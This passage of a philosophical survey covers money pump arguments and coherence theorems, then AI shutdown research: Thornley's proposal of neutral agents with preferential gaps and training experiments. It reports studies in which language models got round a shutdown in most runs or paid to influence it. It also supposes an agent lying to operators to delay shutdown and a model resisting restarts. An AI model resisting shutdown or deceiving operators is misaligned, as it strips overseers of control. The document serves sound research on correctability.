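Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, replies that this single choice can't reveal a cycle. On the theory of preference that Piper attributes to Davidson and colleagues, Mr. S. prefers whatever he chooses. If he chooses only once among the three jobs, the one he takes is by definition the one he most prefers. To have a cycle, he must have compared the jobs on different occasions, so the argument still depends on the series of choices it was meant to avoid. Piper concludes that remembering one's past choices and resolving to stick to them are still relevant.

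The reply depends on identifying preferences with choices. Piper elsewhere regards the difficulty of revealing two conflicting preferences in one choice as a reason to give up that theory. If preferences are dispositions, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at once, just as a person can be disposed to beat one opponent at chess and lose to another without playing either.

But the single choice requires an assumption that the trades don't. Mr. S. is stuck only if he is never permitted to choose an option when he prefers another available one. Gustafsson's book describes a more lenient rule, which excludes an option X only if Mr. S. prefers some other option Y to X and also prefers Y to everything he prefers X to. This rule allows him any of the three jobs and would exclude only A−, the professorship after a bribe. Someone who accepts the lenient rule can therefore accept that Mr. S. has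 cyclic preferences but deny that he is stuck.

For anyone who doubts separability, this is still probably a better argument against cycles than the money pump. Levy's worry, that preferences between two options may not hold when a third is added, has little force in Mr. S.'s case. But this argument does not count against gaps, because the owner can choose the album or A without preferring any other option to the one chosen.

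A more recent group of arguments does concern gaps, and again involves no earlier choices. Suppose the owner can have either of two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Egg | Album |
| Sweetened gamble | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives the owner the same chances of slightly better things, so Stochastic Dominance requires the owner to prefer it. But however the coin lands, the owner will have no preference between the two results. Statewise Maximality therefore allows them to have no preference between the gambles.

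Hare gives a natural argument for the second answer. The owner knows that they would have no preference if they saw how the coin landed, and it seems reasonable to defer to their better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson answer that we can't always defer like this. For example, if one gamble adds $1 to the egg on heads and another adds it on tails, the owner should be indifferent between them now, even though they won't be once they know how the coin landed.

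They also argue for the first answer directly. Take three equally likely events, and add a third prize, nothing at all, that is worse than the egg and the album in every way:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| Second gamble | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| Third gamble | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| Fourth gamble | Album | Egg | Nothing |

1. The first and second gambles differ only in which of two events gives the egg and which gives nothing. The owner can easily compare the egg with nothing, so it shouldn't matter which event brings which. The owner should be indifferent between these gambles.
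2. For similar reasons, the owner should be indifferent between the second and third gambles, and between the third and fourth.
3. By transitivity, the owner should be indifferent between the first and fourth.
4. Those two differ only in which event gives the egg and which gives the album. So it shouldn't matter whether heads brings the egg and tails the album, or the other way round.
5. The owner can therefore swap the prizes in the plain gamble without making it any worse or better. The sweetened gamble is better than this swapped version however the coin lands, so the owner should prefer it to the plain gamble.

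The argument itself doesn't use separability, because nobody in it turns anything down. But steps 1, 2 and 4 rely on the Sure-Thing Principle, since they ignore the event in which the two gambles give the same prize. Francis and Gustafsson defend that principle against preferences like Frieda's by citing Gustafsson's money pump, which assumes separability. They also reject a stronger version of the rival principle because it leads to cycles, and they cite the Upfront Money Pump to show that cycles are irrational. Both their defense of the Sure-Thing Principle and their case against the stronger rival therefore depend on separability.

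In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Harvey Lederman starts from a different principle, Negative Dominance, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence if an agent has gaps over a rich enough range of options, and he develops a theory that gives up independence.

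Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance instead. Suppose a new job comes with $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and you could swap this for an even chance of either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects. You could reasonably prefer the definite offer, even if you can't rank it against either of the other two packages. I think this is a convincing counterexample, since the gamble's lower averages are an obvious reason for the preference.

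Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory that lets agents have gaps will violate transitivity if it also says that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. This further conflict doesn't depend on separability. But to show that it matters, Doody points out that agents who violate transitivity are open to money pumps, and argues that these are more serious than the ones for agents with gaps.

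These results show that an agent with gaps has to give up some attractive principle that an agent with complete preferences could keep, but they don't show that gaps are irrational. One can count this as a drawback of having gaps, and it remains even if forgone options do matter. How serious it is depends on the principle, and Negative Dominance doesn't seem hard to give up.

### Where the premise has a defence

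Separability is an unstated assumption in the 1955 story about Mr. S., who just considers each swap as it comes. Hammond states it, but as one of the conditions that define consistent behaviour, so his theorem can't also be a reason to accept it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat sensitivity to forgone chances as obviously absurd, and compare people who disagree to students who won't learn to ignore sunk costs. Siniscalchi is more open about the alternatives but treats the choice as a matter of taste.

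Elga and Gustafsson do more, since each considers an agent who lets an earlier choice affect a later one and says what is wrong with doing so. Gustafsson assumes the premise in all his main arguments and defends it near the end of his book. Those arguments all depend on that defence, and the argument for completeness depends on the part that seems weakest, which covers an agent who keeps to a plan without acting against any preference.

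| Argument | What it is meant to show | How it depends on separability | Does it defend the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront Money Pump | Cycles are irrational | Directly | Yes, in Gustafsson's book |
| Precaution Money Pump | Gaps are irrational | Directly | Yes, in the same book |
| Gambles on three events | Transitivity | Directly, and through completeness | As above |
| Nina's pump | Her reversal is irrational | Directly | As above |
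| Full argument for independence | Independence | Directly, and through completeness and transitivity | As above |
| Candy bars and sudden death | Continuity | Only through the other three axioms | As above |
| Hammond's theorem | Expected utility theory | Directly, as "consistency" | No, it is a condition of the theorem |
| Sunk cost objection to Ellsberg's preferences | Aversion to ambiguity is irrational | Directly | No, beyond the comparison with sunk costs |
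| Elga's two bets | Probabilities should be exact | Directly | Yes, briefly |
| Representation theorems | What follows from the axioms | Not at all | Not needed |
| All three jobs at once | Cycles are irrational | Not at all | Not needed |
| Francis and Gustafsson's four gambles | Stochastic Dominance holds despite gaps | Only through money pumps cited in its support | No |
| Lederman's conflict | Gaps force a choice between principles | Not at all | Not needed |
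| Doody's conflict | Gaps plus one further principle violate transitivity | Only in judging how serious this is | No |

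## Predictions that capable artificial agents will be coherent

Gustafsson's arguments are about what rationality requires. Writers on artificial intelligence have used similar arguments to predict what capable machines will be like. Their prediction and Gustafsson's claims about rationality could each be true without the other.

### How the requirement became a forecast

According to Thornley, the prediction seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro on AI systems that improve themselves. Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of "vulnerabilities", which are patterns of choice that use up a system's resources without benefiting it. He argued that if a system has no vulnerabilities, its preferences must fit a utility function.

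Ruling out cycles does not establish completeness. The egg owner's preferences are incomplete but contain no cycle, yet Omohundro concluded from the absence of cycles that the system must rank all its options. For risky options, he used a simpler version of a 1987 argument by Green, who had assumed completeness and all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions except independence.

Later writers mostly kept the conclusion without the derivation. They said that "coherence theorems" show that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies, and so to end up with something worse in one respect, and better in none, than they could have had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described a large family of such theorems, all about ways of "shooting yourself in the foot". The argument then goes like this:

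1. Unless an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So their preferences will fit expected utility theory.

Many writers go on to predict that such agents would gather power and resist attempts to turn them off.

### The missing theorem

In 2023 Thornley examined the theorems cited for the first premise and found that none of them states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is not about losses. Showing that an agent who violates one of its conditions would lose anything requires a separate argument, such as a money pump, with its own assumptions.

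The complete class theorem comes closer, because it is about dominated strategies. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of several circumstances it is in and has to choose a policy for responding to what it observes. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, no policy dominates the agent's policy exactly when the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances.

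The proof is geometric:

1. List the utility that each policy would yield in each circumstance. Each policy then corresponds to a point in space.
2. If no available policy dominates the agent's, a flat surface separates the available points from the points that would dominate it.
3. The slope of that surface gives the probabilities.

The first step of the proof requires complete preferences. No single number represents the album's value to the owner of the egg, so that step fails.

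One commenter objected that Thornley was using "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. It concerns an agent that has a price for switching between any two states of the world and never loses money on a round trip. If this agent would pay to go from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would have to be paid to return from the third to the first. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but said it only rules out cycles. It also applies only to agents with a price for every switch. The commenter replied that a plain English summary always leaves out some of a theorem's conditions, and that others had already noticed that no such theorem shows that an agent must have preferences in the first place.

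The two of them agreed about nearly all of the mathematics, so their dispute was partly about a name. But leaving out a condition is harmless only if nobody would question it, and the condition left out here, completeness, is the one people question.

Yudkowsky instead argued that whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction made him money, and the agent would have no reason to refuse. That would work on a myopic agent, but not on one that follows Thornley's policy of refusing anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Yudkowsky then compared the reply to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. He asked for an example of a powerful system that steers the future, has incomplete preferences and still avoids dominated strategies.

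Thornley answered that a rock could just as well count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He told Yudkowsky to imagine instead an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap in its preferences like the one between the egg and the album. Another commenter imagined an agent that keeps track of its past trades and prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas. The commenter asked how a utility maximizer would outcompete this agent.

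These are fair answers to someone who thinks such an agent is impossible, but they are weaker if the doubt is whether anyone will build one, since neither could cite an actual system.

### Two different questions

Whether the lost egg and ten dollars give the owner a reason to refuse A− matters for the philosophical question but hardly matters for the forecast. If training or competition favours machines that refuse A−, there will be such machines, and a proof that they are paying attention to a sunk cost wouldn't change them. Equally, developers could end up with utility maximizers even if separability is false, because utility maximizers happened to score best.

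In money pump arguments, philosophers assume that the agent knows every offer in advance. This assumption makes a money pump a fair test of rationality but can also make it a poor basis for prediction, because real systems often won't know what offers are coming. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it doesn't know the later offers, it might take C when A is also available, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. If it knew these offers were coming, it would see that taking C leads to A minus two cents, and would take A at once. Thornley has since become less sure that advance knowledge is a reasonable assumption about artificial agents, and he allows that this may be a reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

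Some readers defended money pumps as engineering arguments about what a system needs to survive among opponents who want its resources. Others doubted that AI systems will face the pressure that made people partly coherent. But an agent can waste effort even without an opponent. A creature with cyclic preferences about being near apples, bananas or carrots might walk forever around a room containing all three. A creature with a gap between apples and bananas has no such reason to keep walking, so this argument again works better against cycles than against gaps.

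Thornley thinks that developers who simply build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding how it works, may well get something close to a utility maximizer. He mainly denies that the theorems and money pumps make it likely that a powerful agent with preferential gaps would later lose them. Petersen's results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* support him, since an agent that never risks a sure loss doesn't need to lose its gaps to avoid one.

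### Agents that don't mind when they stop

The dispute matters in practice because some researchers want to give artificial agents gaps in their preferences on purpose. An agent that expects to achieve more by running for longer has a reason to stop people from turning it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem of Thornley's about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six conditions, including backward induction, such an agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed.

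So the agent should have no preference either way. This has to be a preferential gap rather than indifference, because if the agent were indifferent, any small improvement to the longer run would make the agent prefer it.

*The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier essay by Thornley, therefore proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown. The agent still has preferences between trajectories of the same length, which give it a reason to work well. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that this condition, together with some others, makes the agent choose lottery X over lottery Y whenever

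Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l).

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes after length l, and each sum covers the same finite set of possible lengths. Unlike an ordinary expected utility, this formula doesn't multiply each term by the probability of that length. The agent acts roughly as you might if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

For example, suppose an assistant is summarising a legal case and cares about its score out of ten. It can put some of its effort into a script that makes late shutdown more likely.

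| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just do the work | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Also write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers its score whenever shutdown comes.

This depends on the script using resources that the agent could otherwise use. If the agent had idle capacity, or could delay its shutdown by telling its operators something false that took less effort to produce than the truth, then neutrality might not require it to refrain. Critics have also asked whether the gaps in the agent's preferences would close as it used its past refusals to settle open choices. Thornley answers that this could only add preferences where there were none, and wouldn't reverse the agent's existing preference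 for a better score at each length. That seems right, but it doesn't help when the agent can resist shutdown without giving up anything it could otherwise use.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a problem about preferences, but in a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to satisfy the person's preferences, and it receives the person's wish to shut it down along with those preferences.

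Thorstad thinks we need better evidence of the danger itself. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad reviews, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut down, or why. Confusion about the instructions probably explains much of the result, though ideally a shutdown request wouldn't need such careful wording.

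### What the trained agents did

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiment, in which simple agents collected coins on a small grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown when the agent steps on it.

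The agents play the same grid many times over, and the experimenters multiply the usual reward by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k).

In this formula, i is the number of the current round, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the length it is choosing now, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a number below one. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in each of the first three rounds. In the fourth round, choosing the short one again cuts the reward by about 15%, while choosing the long one raises it by about 17%.

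The experimenters also keep the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before, because otherwise it could alternate between lengths. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows. The training therefore depends on the agent not knowing its own history, which it would have to remember to follow Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps. The two are compatible because the training is supposed to create the gaps, and the policy is for agents that already have them. But the tests involved no money pumps, so they provide no evidence that trained agents would follow the policy.

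On new grids, agents trained with an ordinary reward always chose one length. The specially trained agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness where an even split between two lengths scores 1. They were also 11% or 17% better, depending on the training method, at collecting the coins available for their chosen length. The researchers had not expected this improvement, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

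In October 2026, the researchers reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results with language models. They repeated the work with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four open models. In training, each model chose when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. For instance, it could deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3 after 50,000 steps, or one scoring 9 or 7 after 100,000. The special reward favoured choosing randomly between the 5 and the 9.

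The researchers then gave the models problems like the one about the legal summary, which had not come up in training. In a second set of problems, the script raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table compares models trained with an ordinary reward with models trained with the special one.

| Model | Randomness between lengths, ordinary / special | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary / special | The same, small gain, ordinary / special |
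|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 / 0.80 | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 / 0.76 | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 / 0.65 | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 / 0.88 | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

The randomness looks more like a gap than indifference. A model that was indifferent about length and wanted a high score would have taken the option scoring 9 every time. These models often took the lower-scoring short option, even though they almost never delivered the weaker work. Noise doesn't seem to explain the effect on shutdown either, because it would pull the rates towards 50%, and two of the models fell below 50% when the gain was small.

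Still, the models are far from neutral. In the main test, each model gave something up to influence its shutdown in at least about two thirds of its answers. The models had learned to choose lengths at random when asked to choose directly, but this carried over only partly to problems with probabilities. All these tests are single questions with the numbers spelled out. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which could make testing more realistic.

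Before any special training, the four models behaved roughly like expected utility maximizers. They took the script in 80% to 99% of answers when it raised the expected score, and in at most 6% when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. One training pass through about two thousand prompts then moved them some distance away from this behavior, with hardly any loss in the quality of work they chose for each length. So coherence of this kind seems to depend on what the training rewards, at least in small models facing simple questions.

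Thorstad's main objection to the proposal is that a neutral agent would forgo large gains. Even if pressing the delay button gives access to a thousand coins instead of one, the agent will still choose the short run half the time. The researchers count it as fully useful because they compare it only with other agents that run for equally long. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off with the money. The man's mistake is to ignore that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

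The comparison is apt, but the agent's designers want it to ignore that effect. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how often an agent has to extend its own running time to be useful. If its users decide how long it runs, it may lose little. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and the researchers plan to test this.

### Are language models too inconsistent to be coherent?

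Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the forecast fails for language models because of how they work. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and produces its answer from those probabilities. Suppose its answers to questions about A, B and C reflect four possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
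| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When the model is asked to choose between A and B, it answers "A" with probability 0.6, because the first and third rankings put A ahead. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.6 to 0.4. A model that always gives the likelier answer therefore has cyclic preferences, and will pay for three swaps that leave it with the option it started with. If it instead samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, two rankings are enough to make its answers inconsistent, because it can answer one question from the first ranking and the next from the second.

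The argument assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent across questions and that it remains uncertain. The second assumption is doubtful but necessary, because if a single ranking had more than half of the probability, the option it placed higher would be the likelier answer in every comparison, and a model that gave the likelier answer would never have cyclic preferences. Goldstein expects the uncertainty to last, because a model has to spread its probabilities to predict varied text and training penalises extreme predictions.

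The newer experiments cast doubt on the claim that incoherence is built into the architecture. With an ordinary reward, the four models in the updated *Towards shutdownable agents* chose the same length almost every time, so rewarding a model for results can evidently make its choices nearly deterministic. The models were fairly consistent even before that training. These results don't refute Goldstein, because a model can answer each question the same way every time and still have a cycle among three options, and the researchers didn't test for cycles. The trouble they had with the order of options also suggests that the models' choices can depend on things that shouldn't matter.

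*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tests the coherence of language models' preferences with a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but if it picks 3 it will also undergo a period of shutdown, whose length is ranked from 0 to 10. Another version replaces the shutdown with human oversight. A model that wanted points and disliked being shut down should pick 3 when the period is short, switch to a lower number at some length, and not switch back as the period grows. The game is a good check for erratic trade-offs, but it can't reveal the kind of cycle Goldstein predicts because each version varies only one penalty.

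Goldstein concedes that the argument applies only when someone puts each question to the model in a fresh conversation. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to. A model that has chosen A over B and B over C can take this into account and choose A over C, even if it would have chosen C in a fresh conversation. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice. Such a model would avoid the money pump by letting its past choices affect its present one.

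Goldstein draws two lessons for safety. People might be able to take resources from a hostile model by money-pumping it, and this would be easier if they kept its conversations short. But a model whose preferences formed during one long conversation might resist being restarted, because it couldn't expect the next conversation to produce the same preferences.
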